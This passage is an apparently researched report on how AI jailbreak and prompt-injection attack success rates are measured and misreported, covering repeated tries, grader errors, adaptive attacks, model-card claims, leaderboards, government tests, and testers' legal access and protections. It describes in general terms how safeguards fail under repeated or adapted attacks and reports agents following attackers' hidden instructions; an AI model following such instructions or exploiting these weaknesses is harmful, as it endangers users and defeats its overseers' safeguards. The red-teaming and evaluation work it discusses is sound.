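When Chouldechova's group reran part of the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings that Huang's group had varied, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose sharply under some of them. Chouldechova's group also sent Llama 2 a set of 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the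 figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated tries may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

The success rate on a single try can reasonably represent a curious teenager typing a dangerous question, and the rate for the best of many tries can represent a determined attacker. It is a mistake to put both kinds of rate in one ranking.

Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks that took several turns. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking based on single messages could therefore differ considerably from one based on conversations.

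### Requests that break no rules

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests, which were meant to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova's group read the requests and found that the rates were high because many requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, could be answered without breaking any policy.

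The group checked the ten requests about politics against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several of the borderline requests asked only whether the model could do something, such as write scripts for a campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeated OpenAI's ban on political activities.

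The same problem affects comparisons between risks. If a chatbot complies with 80% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about hate speech, its safeguards against hate speech may be better, or the requests about adult content may have been milder. A tester could settle this by sampling requests from real users, but usually only the company has those.

### A grader that is right 80% of the time

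Most testers leave the grading to another language model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. The grader makes errors, and the rate it produces is on average:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Here TPR and FPR are the grader's true and false positive rates, and a positive is a successful attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, the grader recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the grader makes a different mix of mistakes on it, so equal grader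 accuracy doesn't make the two scores comparable.

The choice of grader can reverse how attack success rates rank two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two of Anthropic's models and graded the answers in two ways. A simple set of rules gave a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic graders against human judgement on a much larger scale. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, collected 6,642 responses that one grader had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. They then tested four other well-known graders on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses, and the graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

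The sample left out everything the first grader had cleared, including plain refusals that any grader should recognise, so that result makes grading look less reliable than it is overall. But the flagged responses determine the success rate, so errors among them matter most.

Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 392 independent harmless responses have a 98% chance of producing at least one "success", so a perfectly safe system could have a 98% attack success rate. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many tries had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false positives.

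### No successes in 300 tries

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts on a system and all of them fail. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, the tester can ask which rate p would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n attempts with no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n, which also gives the 0.3% limit for a privacy attack that failed on all 1,000 people.

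An upper limit of 1% on the success rate is not very reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If the rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. It reported no successful attacks in 400 evaluations and called this "complete mitigation". With 400 independent attempts, the limit would be about 0.7%. But the evaluations covered only 55 types of attack. If attacks of the same type tend to succeed or fail together, there were effectively only 55 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 5%.

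Even that limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tester's. A real attacker can study how a defence works and design an attack to get round it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined published defences, many with reported attack success rates near zero, and found that most failed once testers adapted their attacks to them.

A defence can also work well against familiar attacks and poorly against others. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), one defence against prompt injection cut the success rate of the most commonly tested type of attack from 15.0% to 2.4%, but cut that of another type only from 18.6% to 12.1%. A tester who used only the common type would have greatly overestimated the protection. Another defence reduced the overall attack success rate to 1.3%, but the system then completed only 13.3% of its ordinary tasks.

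Averages hide such weak spots. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models under the same conditions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the attacks had an average success rate of 29.5%, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 94%. An attacker would choose the one that worked 94% of the time. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes, and adding ten that never work would lower it to about 22% without making the model safer.

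### A pass mark of one in 20

Companies nevertheless use success rates as evidence that their models are safe to release. xAI wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with a California law on AI transparency. Under the framework, xAI wants a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry before releasing it.

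A model that answers 4% of such questions would pass. If each try independently has a 4% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. The criterion as stated also doesn't specify how hard anyone must try to get around the safeguards.

It is also not always clear that a company's test attacks are any good. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version of the model that reasons before answering complied with 7% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 2% with one. The jailbreaks apparently made the requests easier to recognise as harmful. The 2% is therefore weak evidence of how often a competent attacker would succeed, since asking directly worked more often.

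XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gave a related model, Grok 4.1 Fast, a worst-case safety score of 4%, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This is consistent with xAI's figure, which is an average for a different variant, but it would probably have surprised a customer who had read only the model card.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model "stays robust" under "intense adversarial pressure" and complies with 0.73% of the requests it should refuse. In the same month, however, the non-profit research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked reliably on Grok 4.5.

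Both results could be correct. If one attack in 100 worked on 73% of requests and the other 99 never worked, the average would be 0.73%, but an attacker who found that one attack would usually succeed. xAI may also have tested a wider range of requests or had different filters switched on. The model card doesn't include enough detail to explain the difference, because for this test it gives a single percentage without the number of requests, the number of tries or the grader's error rate.

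### Four models ranked by price

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful attempts at a ranking. The team assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these on four models with requests in five areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. They also estimated how much an attacker with their software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

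| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The table is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much weaker safeguards than the other two models in July 2026. Each of the 385 jailbreaks succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five areas, so the expert's 500 must have had an average success rate of at least 11.5% on Grok 4.5, about 16 times the figure in xAI's model card.

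The zero scores are weaker evidence, because finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations of techniques means only that probably fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal. Timm and colleagues calculate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which have defeated many published defences. And since both models scored zero, the test can't show which of them is safer.

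Their grader was much better than a coin flip. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the error rates held for every jailbreak, one would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%:

0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75

In biology the grader missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. But the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so the grader must miss fewer successes when a jailbreak works especially well. Still, some effective jailbreaks probably fell short of the threshold. So few attacks on Claude and GPT succeeded that the human check could hardly measure the grader's miss rate on them.

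FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety" and describes the test as a floor, which it suggests governments could require their suppliers to meet. Such a requirement would be a sensible way to exclude systems that fail against well-known attacks. But treating a pass as proof that a system is secure would be risky, particularly once developers know which kinds of attack they have to block to win a contract.

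### Governments and standards bodies

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used attack success rates to compare three Chinese models, all from DeepSeek, with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). It also responded to 94% of malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

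Grading errors could hardly explain a gap that wide, but the test conditions may not have been equal. CAISI ran the models on its own computers instead of through the companies' services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which outsiders cannot download. CAISI therefore probably compared DeepSeek's models without added filters to American services that may have had them. This is a fair test for a business that plans to download DeepSeek's model and run it without filters, but not for someone who uses DeepSeek's own app.

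In NIST's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report's tests covered three models from one company, so they can't show that about foreign AI in general.

In a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as handling a user's email. For each model and task, CAISI found which of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. This imitates an attacker who prepares, and the separate scenarios keep an attack that was merely lucky on the first set from inflating the rate.

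*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons grades a model's answers to hazardous requests, then repeats the test with well-known jailbreaks and reports the drop in score as the "Resilience Gap". MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. This is good evidence that familiar jailbreaks weaken the safeguards of most models.

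However, the gap between a model's safety in normal use and under attack is a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 99% of requests normally and 89% under attack, while another gives safe answers to 70% and 65%. The second has the smaller gap but is less safe in both conditions. Buyers also couldn't have used the first results to choose a model, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the models.

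European law requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify which tests count. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, combined 19 public benchmarks into letter grades for the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for such models. When they counted the worst result for each test item instead of the average, the 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. They also reworded the requests to make the test less predictable, but a human reviewer found that 17% of a sample of the reworded requests no longer tested the same harm.

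The group doesn't present the grades as a measure of legal compliance, but readers may take them that way. Of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

### What fixed tests are good for

The main argument for benchmarks is that a test with fixed conditions can reveal when a new version of a model is worse than the last. The table gives an example, comparing the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 with its successor using xAI's own figures from the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Lower rates are better.

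| xAI's test | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests in chat | 7% | 0% |
| Complied with them under jailbreaks | 2% | 0–2% |
| Carried out harmful tasks as an agent | 14% | 30% |
| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions as an agent | 5% | 33% |

A customer who wanted a chatbot might have welcomed the new version, but one who wanted an agent to read email had good reason to worry. Neither would have known this if the test had not been repeated. xAI may have changed how it ran the tests, or the newer model may simply have been better at completing tasks, including an attacker's. Either way, a rise from 5% to 33% is reason to investigate, even if nobody can say how often real attackers would succeed.

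FAR.AI could make a similar comparison because it had run the same jailbreaks on two versions of Grok. In biology, the expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none of the ten reached the threshold on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

Fixed tests are also good at exposing very large differences, such as that between 385 universal jailbreaks and none, but they are much less useful for small ones. In the example from Chouldechova's group, grading errors alone created a 14-point difference between equally vulnerable systems on the same test. A fixed test also loses value as developers learn to pass it, and PANAME's public library of attacks carries the same risk.

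### What a usable report contains

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its chatbot has an attack success rate of 4%. The regulator can't tell whether that is good or bad. A more useful report would explain that in July, outside testers took 300 requests at random from a list that experts had checked against the company's policy, and sent them to the public version of the chatbot with its usual filters on. The testers had up to ten tries at each request and could change their approach after a refusal. Human graders used a published definition of success and found that the testers had succeeded on 12 of the 300 requests. The true rate for such attacks is therefore probably between 2% and 7%.

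If a program does the grading, the report also has to give its error rates, measured separately for each system and each type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. It should give the success rate of the best single attack as well as the average, and the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused. A company that reports no successes should state the upper limit on the success rate that its number of independent attempts supports, and whether the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks.

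The testers should also repeat the whole test. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a rate from one session may not be reproducible in an audit, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. The testers should also keep every individual response, because Chouldechova's group found that a flawed comparison often can't be corrected afterwards without them.

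## What access and legal protection do outside testers have?

Outside testers can repeat an attack only while the company keeps the same model running and their accounts open. The company also decides how much of the model testers can see, and its terms of service may forbid the attack.

### What a tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table gives examples of what each allows.

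| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Hand-written jailbreaks, surrogates |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Membership tests based on loss |
| White-box | The parameters, the internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune | Jailbreaks calculated from the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | A direct search for a novel in the training data |

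Token probabilities count as grey-box access here, though Ertan and colleagues counted them as black-box.

A tester who sees only a model's answers has to guess which inputs to try, because there are too many to try them all. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. Fine-tuning can also reveal whether the model still has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues add that black-box access hides the separate parts of a system. For example, a novelist whose extraction attempt fails can't switch off the output filter to see whether it blocked the text.

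"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. Some of the paper's contributors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from more access to them. But the conclusion hardly depends on trusting them, since a tester with white-box access can run every black-box test and others too.

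But more access doesn't always give a more relevant answer. GAO wanted to know whether an ordinary person could get an attack plan from a chatbot, so a consumer account was the right access. Customers might never find a jailbreak that was calculated from the model's parameters. White-box access helps most when an attack fails, because a model that withstands a stronger attack gives better grounds for confidence.

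Access to a model's parameters also doesn't replace access to its training data. Anyone can download Llama, but novelists who want to know whether Meta trained it on their books still have to infer this from its behaviour. OLMo 2's training data is public, so they can search it for their books.

Companies worry that auditors with deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on a model without letting them copy its parameters, or having them work in a secure room while legally bound to confidentiality. When they wrote in January 2024, the known voluntary audits of leading closed models had relied on queries and limited documentation. GAO's investigators had no greater access in 2026. Many of the most detailed studies of memorization have used Llama and OLMo 2, so outsiders understand those models better than the chatbots most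 people use.

### Models that change or disappear

Google told GAO that the tests had used earlier versions of its models. Nearly any company can say this by the time a tester publishes. If a retest of the new version finds no problem, the update may have fixed it, or the problem may have failed to appear by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 100 attempts, and none in another 100 after an update. If the true rate were still 1%, 100 attempts would produce no harmful answers about 37% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of a fix.

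Old models can themselves also be evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, imagine a publisher whose articles a chatbot has reproduced. The developer replies that the model only predicted ordinary journalistic language. The publisher could test models of similar size released before and after an article appeared. If only the later models can reproduce it, the developer's explanation is unlikely. The earlier models are a good negative control, but the developer may have retired them and may object to the cost of running them again.

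Sometimes the records have also been deleted. Canada's immigration department used a tool called Chinook to show officers visa applications in spreadsheets, which it deleted every day. When applicants challenged a refusal, the court said the deletion "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to stop.

A tester can keep a record of the test by saving every prompt and answer with the date and model version, but nobody can ask the model new questions after it is retired.

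### Terms of service and suspended accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, whatever the tester's motive. A company could close the tester's account or sue. The group found evidence of a way to appeal at only three of the seven: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

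The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper and the concept artist who got Midjourney to produce near-copies of film frames. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without explanation. Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the tester's credit card and email address.

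Some terms targeted copyright claims. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Under such terms, a copyright owner who finds good evidence may lose the access needed to collect more.

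It is hard to tell how much research these rules prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with other researchers, and they acknowledge that this left out people deterred from testing at all. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but a tester planning months of work can't count on that and may choose a less controversial question.

### Is a jailbreak hacking?

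The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. The law is unsettled on whether a jailbreak counts. Some violations are also crimes, though the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also may not cover tests for racial bias or copied text, because those aren't necessarily security flaws.

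Outside testers may also face liability under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing output from generative AI. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), opponents said the request was premature and too broad, and that it didn't explain which technical measures the researchers would need to get round. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought that section 1201 didn't apply to most of the proposed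 research but that using some prompts might violate it, and it believed researchers who said the law was discouraging them.

The Librarian refused the exemption. The Register had found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't help. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). An exemption would not have helped Southen, because it can't make Midjourney reopen an account.

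The refusal had a benefit for testers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. It reports that the office does not consider three common methods to violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around query limits. The account comes from an interested party, since it describes the work of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification. The center also warns that other research techniques may still violate section 1201, for instance by defeating encryption, or the computer-misuse law.

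The Librarian agreed with the Register that research on AI security and trustworthiness deserves Congress's attention. The next round of exemptions has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the proposals into ten classes and sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments. Even if one of them covers AI research, testers would probably have to wait until October 2027 for an exemption.

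### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows published rules. It would treat the tests as authorized under computer-misuse law and waive the terms of service that forbid them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

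Several companies already protected people who reported traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. But Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so testers whose findings would embarrass the companies had little assurance of protection. OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The group welcomed this but found the scope unclear, because a journalist, for example, might not count as an academic.

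One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. The group replies that protection would depend on what testers did, judged afterwards. Someone who used a bomb plan or sold a jailbreak would have broken the rules and could still be sued or prosecuted. This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because a promise not to sue honest testers doesn't protect anybody else.

It is less convincing for the technical safe harbour. If a company leaves a suspicious account open and investigates later, a real attacker may already have the plan. The group accepts that it is hard to tell researchers from attackers. It suggests that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or that companies review suspensions through an independent appeals process.

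If testers need approval in advance, the company could also trace each organisation's queries and give testers better answers than it gives the public. Meta's treatment of the Japanese regulators' searches shows that this is a realistic worry. A tester with approved access would therefore need to repeat some queries from an ordinary account, and the safe harbour would have to protect those queries too.

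A safe harbour also wouldn't help everyone who uses these attacks for accountability. The Department of Justice's definition of good-faith research requires testers to use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues want a safe harbour to cover testing for any behaviour that a company's policies forbid, and would bar companies from limiting research just because it goes against their interests. Even so, a newspaper collecting evidence for a lawsuit may not qualify. Companies' promises also can't protect testers from criminal law, which matters when testing involves images that are illegal to generate for any purpose.

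### Official powers

Governments can demand access that a company would refuse to a researcher. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models. The Commission can ask for access through a company's query interface or by other technical means, including source code.

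Article 92 doesn't prescribe any particular attack, so the Commission's experts could run a weak set of jailbreaks or a strong one. The Act's rules on providers' own adversarial testing, which providers must describe in their technical documentation, don't prescribe one either.

The American arrangement is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so it is too early to say whether the auditors will have to attack the models or only check that each company follows its own procedures. The auditors will also work for the companies they audit. Longpre and colleagues raise the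 same conflict of interest about outside testers chosen by companies.

### Evidence to get evidence

Litigants can ask a court to order a company to disclose information that outsiders can't see, but the court will usually want to know why they need it. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because litigants need evidence to justify the request and can't get that evidence without access.

They found 24 criminal proceedings in which the defence had asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. In 21 of them, the court did not order disclosure. In one California case, the court thought that published descriptions of the method and earlier validation studies were enough. The program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, had produced much of that evidence.

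The figure of 21 out of 24 covers one DNA program, so it isn't an estimate of how often courts refuse access to AI models. In each of the three exceptions, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in similar software. In one of them, a New Jersey case, the defence cited a program called FST. A reviewer of FST's code had found that it left out some DNA data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have seen this from the published method, and the reviewer had the code only because another court had ordered its disclosure.

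In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a COMPAS score in sentencing even though the defendant couldn't examine how the program had calculated it. The court considered it enough that he could check the facts used to produce the score and dispute the result. It also required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits.

A company can also dispute how its product is classified. Derek Mobley, who was rejected for more than a hundred jobs, is suing Workday, which makes software that screens applicants. When his lawyers asked for data from bias tests, Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. Workday referred the lawyers to the employers for records of who had applied and been rejected,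 and the employers referred them back to Workday.

Even when a lawsuit opens up a company's records, the search can go badly. OpenAI let the Times and other newspapers search its training data on two of its virtual machines. In November 2024, after the newspapers had searched for more than 150 hours, all their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer rely on the recovered data to trace their articles. They then sent OpenAI nearly 500 million requests to admit facts, and OpenAI called the requests unreasonable. The two sides later agreed to search for web addresses and for matching runs of six words, a method that can miss paraphrases.

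The writers suing Meta received some of their evidence too late for the main ruling. They learned of two internal databases only because a document Meta had handed over linked to them. In November 2025 the court allowed them to look further into Meta's records, five months after it had ruled that training on their books was fair use.

### When queries can replace internals

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A litigant who can't see a model's parameters may learn enough if they can query the model, read records of users' conversations and get the computing power to run systematic tests. A company that considers its code a trade secret might prefer to offer that access instead.

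They propose a three-part test for judges. First, the judge asks whether the litigant can already prove the claim, and whether the litigant could prove it with everything the company has. The request goes ahead only if the answers are no and yes. Next, the judge compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce what the litigant is complaining about:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

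The benefit of access is what the litigant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the company's possible loss, weighted by how likely that loss is. The company may also offer an alternative that serves the litigant's purpose equally well.

Suppose a publisher needs, at minimum, to query several old models. This would save the publisher $200,000 and expose the developer to an expected loss of $50,000, so the ratio of benefit to expected loss is 4. Searching the training data might be worth $1 million to the publisher at an expected loss of $200,000. That ratio is 5, so the judge would favour the request. A request for a copy of the model, worth $100 million to the publisher at an expected loss of $50 million, would fail because its ratio is only 2.

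The formula requires each side to explain its reasons, but it doesn't provide the numbers. The developer knows far more than the judge about how much a leak would cost, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The cost of obtaining access elsewhere is also a poor measure of how useful that access would be as evidence, since an expensive dataset may reveal little.

Whether queries are enough depends on the claim being tested. A tester can find out whether a lender approves men more often than women by collecting enough decisions, provided the lender answers honestly. Proving that a company trained on a particular novel is much harder, because membership tests detect so little without a comparison model. More computing power wouldn't help much unless the tester also knew enough about the training data to build a comparison model. If the novelist can't inspect the internals of the company's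 model, searching the training data would therefore help much more than any number of queries.

Conversation records can show how often ordinary users receive protected text, which neither the parameters nor the training data can show. OpenAI resisted keeping these records because they contain private conversations. In May 2025 a judge ordered it to preserve records that it would otherwise have deleted, and that general duty ended in September. Removing names and other identifying details would reduce the intrusion, though users may still reveal who they are in what they write.

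### What to tell the company, and when

Security researchers normally tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. Longpre and colleagues suggest rules that require testers to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Testers who come across other people's private data must stop, report it and delete their copies. Ahmed and colleagues gave four companies 90 days' notice before publishing their extraction of books.

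The 90-day delay before publication gives a company time to block a jailbreak before criminals learn of it, and to correct a tester's mistakes. The delay is harder to justify when a tester finds that a model retains the text of a novel. The company can add a filter in that time, but the text will still be in the model, and the public will have waited three months to learn about it.

Giving notice is riskier for a litigant, because the company may change the model or delete records. The newspapers suing OpenAI asked it by letter to preserve evidence, but nearly a year after the Times sued, they learned that OpenAI had not been keeping all of its conversation records. A litigant should therefore save the prompts and answers before contacting the company.

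Jailbreaks can work on several companies' models, so a tester who warns only one company may leave the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The standard form should make findings easier to reproduce. The shared system would have to keep working jailbreaks confidential among many more people.

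Testers also have to decide what to leave out when they publish their findings, as GAO did when it withheld its techniques and the chatbots' plans. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers share findings only with close contacts because they are unsure what they may publish, which makes the work harder to reproduce.

A tester who keeps a dangerous transcript private can publish a hash of the file on the day of the test to guard against later accusations of tampering. If a court or regulator later asks for the transcript, anyone with access to it can recompute the hash and compare the two. A match would show that the transcript hasn't changed since that day, but not that the chatbot wrote it.
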